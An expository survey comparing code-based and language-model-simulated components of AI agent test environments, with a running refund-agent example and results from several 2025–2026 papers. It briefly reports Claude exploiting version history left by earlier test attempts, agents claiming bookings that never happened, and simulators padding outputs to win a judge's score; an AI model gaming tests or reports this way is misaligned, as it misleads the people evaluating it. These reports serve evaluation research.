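# Computed and model-simulated parts of agent test environments

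## What an agent environment consists of, and how each part can be supplied

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It takes an action, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message, then reads the result and repeats this until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. Developers test agents before giving them real work. Some tests measure whether an agent can do a job, and others whether it misbehaves when it gets the chance. Both kinds need an environment, which is everything outside the agent that receives its actions and returns results, such as files, websites, company records and people.

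Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, cite cost, safety risks, privacy and the difficulty of running the same situation twice as problems with testing in the real world. Testers therefore build substitute environments for the agent or model under test, called the *target*. Each part of a substitute can be a *computed component*, which gets its state and answers from executed code, or a *model-simulated component*, whose answers come from a second language model called the *simulator*. For example, a computed refund tool changes a row in an actual database, while a model-simulated one returns an answer written by the simulator, without a database.

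Suppose a customer asks an online shop's refund agent for her money back on a kettle. The agent has to find out whether the shop owes her a refund and, if so, pay it. Its environment consists of an order database, a refund rule (say, money back within 30 days of delivery), a payment service, the customer, a courier's tracking page that shows when the parcel arrived, and a clock. A tester could supply each of these in several ways.

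### Action, transition, observation

At any moment the environment holds a set of facts, its state, which researchers write as *s*. The agent takes an action *a*. The action changes the state, and this change is the transition:

s' = T(s, a)

The environment also shows the agent something, the observation:

o = O(s, a)

The agent reads *o*, picks its next action, and the loop starts again from *s'*.

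Suppose the order database lists the kettle as delivered, with £40 paid and nothing refunded. The agent calls the refund tool with the order number. T sets the order's status to "refunded" and records £40 going out. O produces a line of text, perhaps "Refund of £40 accepted". A badly built tool can fail at either one alone. It might return the right line but leave the database unchanged, or update the database correctly but return gibberish. Fidelity, meaning how closely a component matches the real thing, therefore needs separate measurements for transitions and observations.

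Notation varies slightly between papers. In *AgentMercury*, Jeong and Yoon (2026) compute the observation from the state after the action. When T is a fixed function, this makes no important difference, because *s* and *a* already determine *s'*. When the next state depends partly on chance, T gives a probability for each possible next state, which is the general form Li and colleagues use.

The observation usually covers only a small part of the state. The refund agent sees the order it looked up, but not the other orders, the bank's ledger or what the customer left out of her message. Such a setting is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. Li and colleagues give the example of WebArena, a set of working websites for testing web agents, where the agent sees only the open tab or the visible part of a page. Very different states can produce the same observation. For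 example, the refund agent sees "Refund accepted" whether the money will arrive or the bank will return it tomorrow. The agent therefore cannot choose well from the latest observation alone and has to infer the rest of the state from its history, the whole sequence of what it has done and seen.

The environment's later answers must still be consistent with hidden facts. If the agent refunds a kettle at step 3 and looks up the order at step 12, the order should show the refund.

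### The parts of an environment

Stored state and tools form the core of most environments. A widely copied design comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents with a retail half and an airline half. The retail half holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, which the agent can reach only through 15 tools. Seven of those tools can change the data. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that later audits found faults in the original version's tasks and scoring, which undermine its scores more than its design.

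An environment's code enforces some rules, while others are only written down. In τ-bench, an agent that tries to use a payment method missing from the customer's profile gets an error it cannot bypass. But the airline's baggage allowances appear only in a policy document, and the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. Jeong and Yoon deliberately include rules in their business environments that should hold but that the software does not enforce. For instance, an event in one service may require a new record in another, which appears only if the agent creates it. A payment tool that rejects late refunds blocks the refund agent's mistake, while one that pays any refund leaves the mistake in the accounts for the tester to find.

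The state also includes documents, which have to be consistent with one another. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) simulate a smartphone with twelve apps and fill it with 400,000 to 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of invented content per user. They generate this content so that the people in the contacts list match those in the email inbox and the calendar has room for its events.

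The shop runs its own order database, but other organizations run the outside services it uses, such as payment and courier services. Those organizations hold the services' state and may change how the services behave without telling the shop.

People fit the same loop, since writing to a customer is an action and the customer's reply is the observation. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) splits the state of τ-bench into a database and a user. The user part consists of the user's identity, the preferences revealed so far and the progress of the conversation. The customer also sees only part of the world. In *Thinkingbox*, a benchmark of business workflows, the simulated customer reads the conversation and its own private brief but has no tools and can't see the company's records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces the benchmark, treats this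 customer as part of the environment and keeps it the same for every agent compared.

Time and chance are easier to overlook than the other parts of an environment. In the refund example, the clock determines whether the 30 days have passed. In many tests, nothing happens until the agent acts. *RetailBench* (2026), for example, has agents run a simulated shop in which the next day begins only when the agent calls an end-of-day tool. Froger and colleagues instead let the clock run while the model generates its answer. One of their tasks asks the agent to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes, and a model can fail it just by being too slow. Their environment also has a setting that controls which events the agent is notified about, and a noisy version adds random tool failures and spam email.

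The grader is the code, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded or what behaviour it showed. Unlike the other parts, it returns nothing to the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent said and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Yao and colleagues use code to check that the final database equals the expected one and that the agent's messages contain certain required facts. They multiply the two results, so a run must pass both checks. An agent can still earn full marks if it breaks the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

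Free text written by an agent is hard to judge with code, so testers use a language model. Froger and colleagues compared two graders on 450 hand-labelled runs. A language model judging alone had an agreement of 0.72 with the labels. A grader that used exact checks for rigid fields and a model only for flexible text had an agreement of 0.98.

### Ways to supply a part

The most direct option is to let the agent act on the live website or payment service, so fidelity is not a concern. However, payments move real money, and the site may behave differently the next day. Ding and Wang (2026) explain in *Grounded Scaling* that search engines shuffle their top results for variety, companies show different visitors different versions of a page, and sites personalise what they return or cut off visitors who send too many requests.

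A sandboxed copy keeps much of the real software and removes the consequences. Stripe's *Testing*, the payment company's guide for developers, describes a sandbox in which transactions move no funds and special card numbers trigger declines, disputes and fraud warnings. Stripe's *Test your Billing integration* explains how developers can advance the sandbox's simulated clock to see an annual renewal fail without waiting a year. A copy has to start clean for each run, which can be difficult. Stripe warns that the state of a test card can carry over from one test to the next. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

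Testers can also write their own program to imitate the system, usually a much smaller one. The retail tools in τ-bench are Python functions of this sort. Language models now write such programs too. Jeong and Yoon generated 4,783 business environments this way from short scenarios. These environments still count as computed, because the model writes the program but the answers come from running it.

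Tool outputs can also be recorded and replayed. In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) called nearly a thousand real online tools, saved each request with its output, and later replayed the outputs in place of the live services. Over 124,765 calls by agents under test, 51.5% received a real saved output, either because the request matched a saved one exactly or because a language model judged the two equivalent. Another 13.8% received an answer that the language model composed from the nearest recordings. The remaining 34.7% got an error, which Lu and colleagues chose to return in order to keep invented answers out. They also excluded any tool with memory from one call to the next, because a later call can make an earlier recording wrong. In the refund example, a recording of the kettle order made before the refund would no longer be correct after it.

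A program can supply chance events, such as a late parcel or a payment timeout, through seeded random draws. These draws look random, but the program computes them from a fixed number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. *ARE* (2025), which presents the platform Gaia2 runs on, reports that its environments run identically given the same starting state and seed. A tester could therefore reproduce an event that the agent had no way to predict.

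The remaining option is to have a language model simulate the part. The model receives a description of the part, the history so far and the agent's latest action, and it writes the observation. Yao and colleagues use GPT-4 to simulate customers. One set of instructions describes a woman who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, is in debt and sad, and keeps her messages very short. A language model can also simulate software. Li and colleagues cite WebDreamer, in which a language model predicts how a web page will change after an action.

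A tester can supply different parts in different ways. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool for retesting agents after a change, which can run any subset of the parts live while the rest return recorded answers. A developer can then test a real tool without paying for the model's calls again. Firefly also mixes methods within a single part.

### Repeatable, correct, plausible

Arguments about these options often conflate three properties, none of which guarantees another. A component is repeatable if the same input always gives the same output. It is correct if its output matches what the real system would have done. It is plausible if its output looks right to a person or model reading it.

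Stripe's sandbox refunds show how a component can be repeatable and wrong. On Stripe's live service, a refund can appear to succeed and fail later, or can sit as "pending" before it goes through. In the sandbox, refunds to ordinary test cards succeed at once and never change status. However many times a tester runs the refund agent against such a card, the test won't show what the agent does if it tells the customer the money is on its way and the refund then fails. Stripe provides two special cards that reproduce the delayed outcomes, but the tester has to know to use them.

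Graders can have the same fault. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, one grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, and it would have done so on every run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the benchmark, then 95% after researchers fixed the grading and other faults and made the software around the model less restrictive.

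A component's answers can also vary and still be correct. A customer asked twice when her parcel came may say "Tuesday" once and "it turned up on Tuesday, I think" the next time. Ding and Wang point out that an environment that returns the same false answer to every repeat of a query is perfectly consistent but has a correctness of zero, while one whose answers differ from run to run can be right nearly every time. Yao and colleagues write each customer's brief so that only one final database is acceptable, let the wording differ between runs, and count how often the agent succeeds on every attempt at a task. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding eight times out of eight was about 25%.

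A language model that simulates part of an environment can be made to give the same answer to the same input every time, so repeatability does not distinguish it from code, and a repeatable answer can still be false. Setting the model's temperature to zero makes it always pick the most likely next token, but in practice its answers still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. The number of requests that a server processes together changes the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding errors and sometimes the model's choice of word. The paper also shows how to remove this effect by fixing the order of the additions.

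Plausibility is the easiest of the three to mistake for correctness, because a reader can judge it without access to the real system. Jeong and Yoon asked several language models to write whole business environments from 30 short briefs, then ran structural checks on the results. In one common failure, a model wrote a rule meant to link two services but placed both ends of it inside one service. The text looked valid, and only the checks exposed the error. GPT-5.4 made this mistake on 10 of the 30 briefs. The refund agent's tracking page carries the same risk. "Delivered 14 March, signed for by resident" is just as plausible if the parcel came on the 15th, but on the last day of the refund window, that one-day difference determines whether the customer gets her £40.

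## The case for running everything as code

Executed code rules out one kind of plausible error. If the courier's tracking page reads the delivery date from a stored record, it shows the 15th whenever the record holds the 15th, and the grader can read the same record. Supporters of computed environments want every part of a test to work this way, even when a language model wrote the program. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based environments, lists exact reproducibility and formal verification among the benefits. The main drawback it names is that someone has to build a new program for every environment.

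### What the tester gains

In AgentMercury, Jeong and Yoon's set of business environments, a program computes every transition, so the same starting data and list of actions always lead to the same final state. A tester can therefore rebuild an old run from its actions and score it again if the test was at fault. For example, if the refund grader wrongly failed every agent that also refunded the postage, the tester can correct the rule and rescore the old runs without paying for the agent to repeat them.

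AgentMercury's software leaves some rules unenforced. These rules can appear in a policy document inside the environment, which the agent has to find and read, or in a hidden database check that the grader runs afterwards, such as a query for refunds with no entry in the returns log.

A grader that can read the state also catches failures that the transcript doesn't show. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to add a session to an existing event. Misled by a tool error, the agent created a duplicate event and added the session to that instead. Those tool calls all succeeded, so a judge reading only the transcript could have passed the run. The database showed that the original event had not changed.

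The third advantage is fewer false successes. A simulator can write "Refund of £40 accepted" for an order number that doesn't exist, because nothing forces it to look the order up. A working computed tool searches the orders table first and returns an error when it finds no row. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well language models simulate environments, warns that agents trained on invented feedback learn from corrupted rewards. The benchmark checks a simulator's predictions against correct transitions taken from executable environments. Testers also need a real or executed version to compare a simulator with if they want to know how accurate it is.

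### How Agent World Model builds an environment

The traditional objection to running everything as code is that it takes too much labour. *EnvSimBench* calls the cost of hand-designed environments prohibitive for large-scale training, and τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has only three. In February 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues, from the University of North Carolina and the data company Snowflake, published Agent World Model, a pipeline that uses the language model GPT-5 to build environments. It produced 1,000 of them for about $57 per hundred.

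The pipeline starts from the names of 100 popular websites, which GPT-5 expands into 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop or a vet's booking system. A filter keeps scenarios in which users create, read, change and delete records, and drops read-only ones such as news sites. GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each remaining scenario. The tasks come before the software because they serve as its requirements. For example, a task about cancelling an order requires a table of orders with a status column.

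GPT-5 next writes a database schema, which defines the tables, their columns and the links between them, with only the tables that the tasks need. It then fills the tables with sample records so that every task is possible from the start. For example, if a task involves updating stock, there has to be a product in stock. The average environment has 18.5 tables and 129 records.

GPT-5 then writes the tools, which read or change the database and return a response when an agent calls them. In pilot runs, some environments needed more than 3,000 lines of code, and a model that wrote it all directly often produced tools that didn't fit together. GPT-5 therefore specifies every tool's name, inputs and outputs before writing the Python. The average environment has 35 tools and 1,985 lines of code, and the whole collection has nearly two million lines.

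Finally, GPT-5 writes a function for each of the 10,000 tasks that compares the database before and after the run and lists what changed. A language-model judge reads this list and the transcript, then labels the run as completed, partially completed, an agent error or an environment error. Wang, Xu and colleagues added the judge because strict checks give wrong results when a synthetic tool malfunctions. In one of their cases, an agent had to create a routine, and the database looked the same before and after the run. A strict check would have failed the run, although the transcript showed that the agent had done the task.

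The pipeline runs the code as GPT-5 writes it and sends any error message back for another attempt, up to five times. It then checks that the finished server starts, responds and lists its tools. A program can pass this check and still do the wrong thing when an agent uses it.

### Training in executed and simulated environments

Wang, Xu and colleagues built the environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. They trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model, on 526 of the environments. For comparison, they trained the same models with the same tasks and tools, with GPT-5 writing the environment's responses. They tested every model on three outside benchmarks: BFCLv3, which tests function calling, τ²-bench, and MCP-Universe, which uses real online tools. The table gives overall scores in per cent and model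 sizes in billions of parameters.

| Benchmark | Model size | Before training | Trained with GPT-5 as the environment | Trained in executed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3 | 8 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3 | 14 | 61.3 | 67.7 | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 4 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 22.6 |
| τ²-bench | 8 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| τ²-bench | 14 | 36.7 | 31.4 | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
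| MCP-Universe | 8 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe | 14 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 12.3 |

Executed code leads in all nine rows, but the margins vary widely. The MCP-Universe percentages imply a set of 179 tasks, so the smallest model solved only one more task there when trained with executed code than with a simulator. Simulator-trained models also win some categories. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, for example, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.2% after training with a simulator and 23.5% after training with executed code.

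In a second experiment in the same paper, Wang, Xu and colleagues trained models in the executed environments with a judge that saw only the transcript. On BFCLv3, those models scored 51.9%, 55.5% and 65.4%, from smallest to largest, about the same as the simulator-trained models. On τ²-bench they scored 15.7%, 26.4% and 31.0%, again with no clear advantage over simulation. Much of the benefit of code therefore seems to come from letting the grader read the database, rather than from the tools' more accurate answers. This interpretation is tentative because the two experiments were not designed as a pair, but it fits the case of the duplicate event, where the tools' answers alone would have misled the judge.

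Running environments as code doesn't guarantee useful training either. The same paper tested EnvScaler, another collection of 191 executable environments. Training on it gave the 8-billion-parameter model the best τ²-bench score of all, 39.4%, but cut its BFCLv3 score to 36.8%, far below the scores of both the untrained model and the one trained in simulation. The choice of environments can evidently matter more than whether they run as code. The simulator, GPT-5, dates from 2025, so a newer one might narrow the gap.

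Jeong and Yoon also report gains from executed environments. After training in AgentMercury, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 12.3% to 15.7% on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office workflows that they had not used to design the environments. Its score on the customer-service part fell from 9.2% to 5.6%. They did not train a model in a simulated version, so their result shows that training in executed environments can help, but not that training in simulated ones would help less.

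### Checking a copy against the real tool

The scenarios in Agent World Model include "Gmail", "Jira" and "Stripe Dashboard". GPT-5 wrote these from little more than a name, so the "Stripe Dashboard" environment is Python code that reflects GPT-5's assumptions about Stripe. It will handle refunds consistently, but may not handle them as Stripe does. The model guesses when the environment is built instead of during the test run, and any mistake stays in the code until somebody finds it.

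One way to find such mistakes is to record the real tool's responses and compare. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, a workplace platform with chat and calendars. Using real accounts would have exposed private data and made the tests hard to repeat, so the researchers set up test accounts. People wrote valid calls for each tool and recorded the real responses. A language model then altered those calls to make them fail in four ways: a value of the wrong type, a missing field, a number out of range, or contradictory inputs. The researchers also sent the altered calls to the live service and kept those that produced proper error messages.

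A language model then wrote a Python imitation of each tool from its input specification and these recordings. Each imitation checks the inputs, looks up the objects they refer to, changes the stored state and returns a response in the real tool's format. If an agent tries to add an event to a calendar that doesn't exist, the imitation should reject the request, as Lark would.

Wang, Niu and colleagues checked the result on 50 recorded interactions with Lark's 14 tools, half successes and half failures. They first rebuilt the state the real service had held before each call, so that a missing user or calendar could not cause a false mismatch. The imitation matched Lark on whether the call succeeded in 47 of the 50 cases (94%). Code that a model had written from the documentation alone matched in 29 (58%), rejecting 13 of the 25 valid calls and accepting 8 of the 25 invalid ones. The similarity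 of the responses' wording to the real text also rose, from between 0.21 and 0.23 to about 0.74 on three standard measures.

These figures are the best evidence here that code can match a real service, and also a warning about code that nobody has checked against one. On a test split evenly between successes and failures, 58% is only slightly better than guessing. However, the check covered only Lark, and with just 50 cases, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. Because the researchers rebuilt the correct state before each call, the result also doesn't show whether the imitation would stay correct after 20 calls in a row.

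### Making real services predictable

Ding and Wang take the argument beyond test environments. *Grounded Scaling*, their position paper of June 2026, contends that progress in AI agents depends on predictable environments as well as on computing power, chiefly because small failure rates at each step add up over a long task. They set four conditions for an environment to count as deterministic:

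- The same query gives consistent results, within a stated limit on how out of date they may be.
- Results appear in order of relevance to the request, without shuffling for variety or experiment.
- The agent can check each result, such as a price or a stock level, against the true state through an independent channel.
- Responses arrive within a declared time.

Both authors work for Alibaba Group, which runs online marketplaces. They recommend using commercial platforms, such as wholesale sourcing and retail sites, as environments once these platforms offer agents a stable interface. They call wholesale sourcing their strongest concrete example and describe several other industries as predicted rather than measured cases. The paper's conclusion suits their employer's business, so the evidence for it deserves a close look.

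Ding and Wang's paper also gives less support to synthetic test environments than its title suggests. They argue that a simulation contains only the states its designers anticipated, checks success against its own rules instead of real outcomes, and needs somebody to specify the reward. Those criticisms apply to a Python copy of a shop as much as to a language model simulating one. Their paper supports predictability, preferably in the real service.

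To their credit, they say what would count against their position. They would abandon the framework if the measured reliability of environments failed to predict agents' success on multi-step tasks across domains. They would also retract the position if deployed agents finished more than 90% of workflows of eight or more steps on today's typical commercial interfaces, which respond promptly but may personalise their rankings and offer no independent check. A further test would compare training on data from real commerce, simulation and a model's own output, and their central hypothesis would be weaker if the real commerce data did no better.

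Ding and Wang also propose a cheap experiment on τ-bench. A program would replace a fixed share of correct tool responses, from 0% to 30%, with plausible wrong ones, such as a price that is 5% off. If agents succeeded about as often at every error rate, the theory would have failed. They have not run the experiment, so the paper argues for the theory without testing it.

If an agent will see shuffled search results after release, a test that never shuffles them omits part of what the agent will have to handle. Seeded random draws partly solve this, because they add variety that the tester can reproduce.

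### Bugs in synthetic code

The strongest objection to synthetic environments is that much of their code has bugs. Wang, Xu and colleagues had two language models review 100 of their environments. In GPT-5.1's review, 74% of the environments had at least one bug, and bugs made 14.0% of the tasks impossible. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's review, the figures were 83% and 11.5%. People who inspected the bugs traced 44% of them to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle, such as missing values, and 14% to operations that broke the database's own rules. About 4% of training runs hit an environment error.

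*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found a worse problem in websites generated by language models. In the raw versions, only 48.6% of tasks could be completed within a limited number of actions. Simple rule-based checks removed structural errors but missed faults that blocked a task partway through, and a single review by a language model still missed many of those faults.

Such faults distort a test. If 12% of the tasks are impossible, a perfect agent scores 88%, and the missing points look like the agent's failures. In training, an impossible task penalizes correct behavior. Wang, Xu and colleagues also mention incomplete state updates, where a tool changes only part of what it should, so even a computed environment can report a false success. If the refund tool had that fault, the grader would find no refund in the database and might blame the agent.

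Defenders reply that, unlike a stream of generated answers, a program can be tested before anyone uses it and stays fixed once repaired. According to Li and colleagues, builders usually run the code in a sandbox, unit-test individual functions, or carry out a sequence of tool calls known to be correct and compare the final state with the expected one. That last check would expose an impossible task before any agent lost points on it.

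*InfiniteWeb* (2026) instead requires a generated website to work only in the places that its tasks reach. A model-written test might check that a search for products under $50 returns only the items at $29.99 and $45.00. The website's code and its tests use the same data, and the model repairs the code until every test passes or it runs out of attempts. This approach is sensible for measuring whether an agent can do a known job, but it is riskier in a test for misbehaviour, where the agent may do something that no task called for and reach untested code.

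Checking environments seems to pay off. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, agents learned better in verified websites than in raw ones, where the website caused many of the failed attempts. Using a better model to write the environments may not be enough. When Wang, Xu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write them, 99% of the code passed the start-up check, compared with 87% for GPT-5, but 89% of the environments still contained a bug. Newer models have not removed the problem either. In Jeong and Yoon's trial, the best models' environments passed all 12 structural checks for only 25 of 30 business briefs when written without a worked example.

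### Actions the author did not expect

A bug-free environment still covers only what its author put in it. Agent World Model makes this limit strict by design, since it creates a table or tool only when one of its ten tasks needs it. An agent with a clever or harmful idea will often have no tool to carry it out. For example, if the author wrote no email tool, the run cannot show whether the refund agent would have emailed the courier's manager.

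The omissions matter most for safety tests. Every task in Agent World Model begins after login, so the environments do not train agents to respect access limits or test whether they do. Wang, Xu and colleagues also did not test deliberately corrupted records, malicious tool outputs or instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. They say work on adversarial robustness and access control should come before anyone deploys an agent trained this way.

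One answer is to build more environments, which now takes few resources. When Wang, Xu and colleagues trained their smallest model on 10 environments, its performance fell sharply. With 100 it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved again. Another answer is to build the business first and write the tasks afterwards, as Jeong and Yoon do in AgentMercury, so the software can contain services and records that a particular task never uses. Both approaches give an agent more to do, but it still gets only an error when it tries something the program has no code for.

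Some parts of an environment can't be specified in code at all. In *Code as Agent Harness*, Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make a broad case for agents acting through code, because people and programs can run it, inspect it and store its state. But they don't count physical conditions or human intentions as code. A program can record that a customer received a parcel or asked for a refund, but it has no data from which to compute how the customer will react when the agent asks for a photograph of the product.

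Defenders can fairly reply that much valuable work happens in databases and business software, whose rules people have already written down. But what they choose to run as code shows the limits of this argument. Agent World Model leaves out conversation and information retrieval, and even τ-bench uses a language model to play the customer.

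## The case for letting a model play the environment

An agent's search tool has to return something for every query, but nobody can write the whole web as a Python program. A hospital's records system or a bank's internal software is also hard to reproduce, because outsiders have never seen the code. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about such systems and can generate what they would probably return. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for using a model this way. The team, at Alibaba, trained two language models specifically to simulate environments, and acknowledges that simulation gives up determinism in return for covering systems that are impractical to write as code.

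### Systems that testers cannot copy or afford to run

Wang, Niu and colleagues needed test accounts and a live service they could call to build their imitation of Lark, the workplace platform. Testers often have neither. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that the original system is unavailable and only logs of earlier sessions remain. In their method, Trace2Env, a language model turns the logs into a reference file called a worldbook. The worldbook lists the possible actions and the kinds of facts the environment holds, and it includes the recorded exchanges and the rules that recur in them. Comparing a call that succeeded with a similar one that failed may reveal a precondition.

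During a test, a second model consults the worldbook and a record of the current session before it writes each answer. It has to keep the two separate, because logs from the kettle shop could show what a refund confirmation looks like but not whether this customer has already had her refund. Trace2Env therefore marks some old exchanges as usable only for their format. The method can't recover behavior that the logs don't contain. If no logged agent tried to refund an order after day 30, the simulator has to guess what the shop's software would do.

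Other systems are available but slow. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that run machine-learning experiments. A language model can generate many attempts at once on shared hardware, but each attempt needs its own sandbox and computing time to run. Yang and colleagues had a model read most of the attempts and predict their scores instead of running them, which made training three to four times faster.

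Zuo and colleagues say they simulate more for control than to save money. A live service seldom fails when a tester wants it to, but a tester can tell a simulator in a sentence to produce an intermittent error, a result split over several pages or a batch job that half fails. Code can inject faults too, as the noisy version of Gaia2 does, but a written instruction can also describe a condition by its meaning, such as search results that hint at an answer without giving it, which is much harder to turn into a rule.

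Developers now also use simulated tools in ordinary software testing. *Tool Simulation*, a developer guide from the Strands Agents toolkit, recommends simulating tools when the real ones need live infrastructure, have side effects or don't exist yet. The developer supplies a tool's name, description and output format but leaves the function empty, and a language model writes the result of each call.

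### How to prompt a simulator

The prompts in *Qwen-AgentWorld* have up to five parts. In the example for a Linux terminal, they are:

- Task description: predict exactly what the terminal will display, and stay consistent with earlier commands.
- Action space: the keystrokes an agent can send, including control keys, chained commands and text editors.
- Initial state: an Ubuntu machine with listed software versions, 16 GB of memory and a 64 GB disk with 41 GB free.
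- Demonstrations: sample commands with their outputs, beginning with the download of a code repository.
- Simulation instruction: behave as though only 2 GB of disk space were free, and make the installation of a large software package fail.

The last part describes the failure. When the agent installs PyTorch, a machine-learning library, the download should reach 100%, and the installation should then stop with a "No space left on device" error while unpacking one particular file. Afterwards, the package cache should still list the download and the disk-usage command should show the temporary folder as full, so that an agent investigating the error will find evidence that fits it.

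This prompt gives the disk 41 GB of free space in one part and 2 GB in another, so the simulator has to infer that the instruction overrides the initial state. A real machine would avoid this contradiction, and a tester could produce the same failure by giving it a 2 GB disk. The technique is more valuable for systems the tester doesn't control, such as a courier's tracking page that goes down just after a customer asks for a refund.

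At each step the simulator computes

o' = f(c, h, a)

where *c* is the prompt, *h* the history of actions and observations, *a* the latest action and *o'* the next observation. Unlike the computed environments described earlier, this formula has no separate transition function. The simulator writes the observation without first producing a new state, so a refund exists only as a line of text in the history, and the simulator has to work out its consequences again at every later step.

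A good simulator can follow such reasoning through many steps. Zuo and colleagues describe a case in which an agent tried to fetch a page from a local web server and pass it to a program that formats data. Without running anything, their model reasoned that Node.js was missing, so the server had never started and the fetch would fail silently. The formatter would then receive no input and report a specific error.

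The simulator also needs the full call history. By default, Strands Agents keeps only the last 20 calls for each group of tools that share a state, but it includes the description of the initial state in every prompt. In a long test of the refund agent, the simulator could therefore lose the record of the refund while its prompt still described the order as not refunded. Developers can raise the limit, which the guide suggests for long tests.

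Training a simulator can also teach it to exploit its reward. The Qwen models were trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions, and in the final stage another language model acted as a judge and scored their predictions. The models began to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" because the judge scored them higher. Left uncorrected, this would lead the simulator to report agents' failed actions as successful. The team countered it by using code-based checks for part of the reward and giving the judge stricter rules.

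### What agents learn from simulated practice

The best test of simulated practice is whether it improves an agent's work in a real environment. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with two methods, called Simia. In the first, GPT-5 and o4-mini were given about 5,000 customer-service conversations and generated 90,000 new ones, simulating the customer, the agent and the tool results together. Fine-tuning on these raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's average score on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench from 36.9% to 58.9%, compared with 54.2% for GPT-4o.

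Training with simulated conversations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on τ²-bench from 23.8% to 49.3%, compared with 35.7% when it trained on the original conversations alone. Much of that difference comes from the amount of data. With equal amounts, simulated conversations worked about as well as real ones on two other sets of benchmarks and better on τ²-bench. The simulator wasn't used in the final tests, because τ²-bench runs its own tools. But the 5,000 original conversations came from executed environments, so simulation expanded the real data more than it replaced it.

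Simia's second method is reinforcement learning in which o4-mini simulates the environment and decides whether the agent succeeded. Li, Inan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on OfficeBench tasks that use one office application, then tested it on tasks that use two or three. Before this training, the model scored 57.8% on two-application tasks and 27.3% on three-application tasks. Training in the real OfficeBench environment raised those scores to 60.8% and 28.6%, while training in the simulated one raised them to 64.7% and 34.5%. The percentages imply 51 two-application tasks and 55 three-application tasks, so the model trained in simulation completed two or three more tasks in each group than the one trained in the real environment.

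That result differs from the finding in Agent World Model, where executed code beat a GPT-5 simulator in all nine comparisons. Feedback may explain part of the difference. OfficeBench returns short, fixed failure messages, but in one example the simulator explained that a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected its plan. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* suggests that simulated environments may give more consistent signals that are easier to explore. A simpler explanation is that o4-mini's feedback guided the agent toward correct solutions.

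Li, Inan and colleagues say that language models can simulate environments without the real test data, but their printed prompt for OfficeBench has a slot for that data. The experiment shows that a simulator given such data can replace the running software. It is weaker evidence that a simulator given only the tools' descriptions could do the same.

The Qwen experiments support this. Zuo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on simulated tools and tested it on two benchmarks that check results by running code. On Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 applications, training with ordinary simulation lowered the score from 32.4% to 31.5%, but adding control instructions raised it to 36.1%. On MCPMark, a set of 127 multi-step tasks, the score rose from 21.5% to 24.6% with ordinary simulation and to 33.8% with control instructions. The gains were uneven. Scores on tasks in Notion, a note-taking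 application, rose from 25.0% to 42.9%, while scores on GitHub tasks stayed at 17.4% and those on tasks with Playwright, a browser-automation tool, stayed at zero.

Zuo and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the initial state. A simulator that starts without enough detail about files, accounts and permissions has to invent the rest, so the agent practises on made-up details. I would expect this from the refund case, because a simulator that isn't given the delivery date can't apply a 30-day rule.

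The MCPMark comparison fits that conclusion but can't settle it, because the control instructions both introduced faults and gave the simulator the final state that the task required. That information may have helped more than the harder conditions did.

The quality of the simulator also matters. In another experiment, the team expanded a small pool of real sessions on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, into 4,000 simulated environments. Practicing in these environments raised the agent's score on the benchmark QwenClawBench from 47.9 to 55.0. When a general-purpose Qwen model simulated the environments instead, the score was almost unchanged at 47.8.

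### Invented worlds and the live search engine

For web search, Zuo and colleagues went further and built 1,000 fictional settings. Each was based on a database of 300 to 500 rows of consistent facts, such as a 2029 ranking of smartphones with real brand names and non-existent models. Database queries supplied the correct answers, and a language model wrote questions to match. The trained simulator then acted as the search engine for each setting.

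When the environment's content is fictional, the agent can't answer from memory, so it has to search. It also can't mistake an invented fact for a real one after training, which is a risk when a simulator imitates a real search engine and makes up plausible results.

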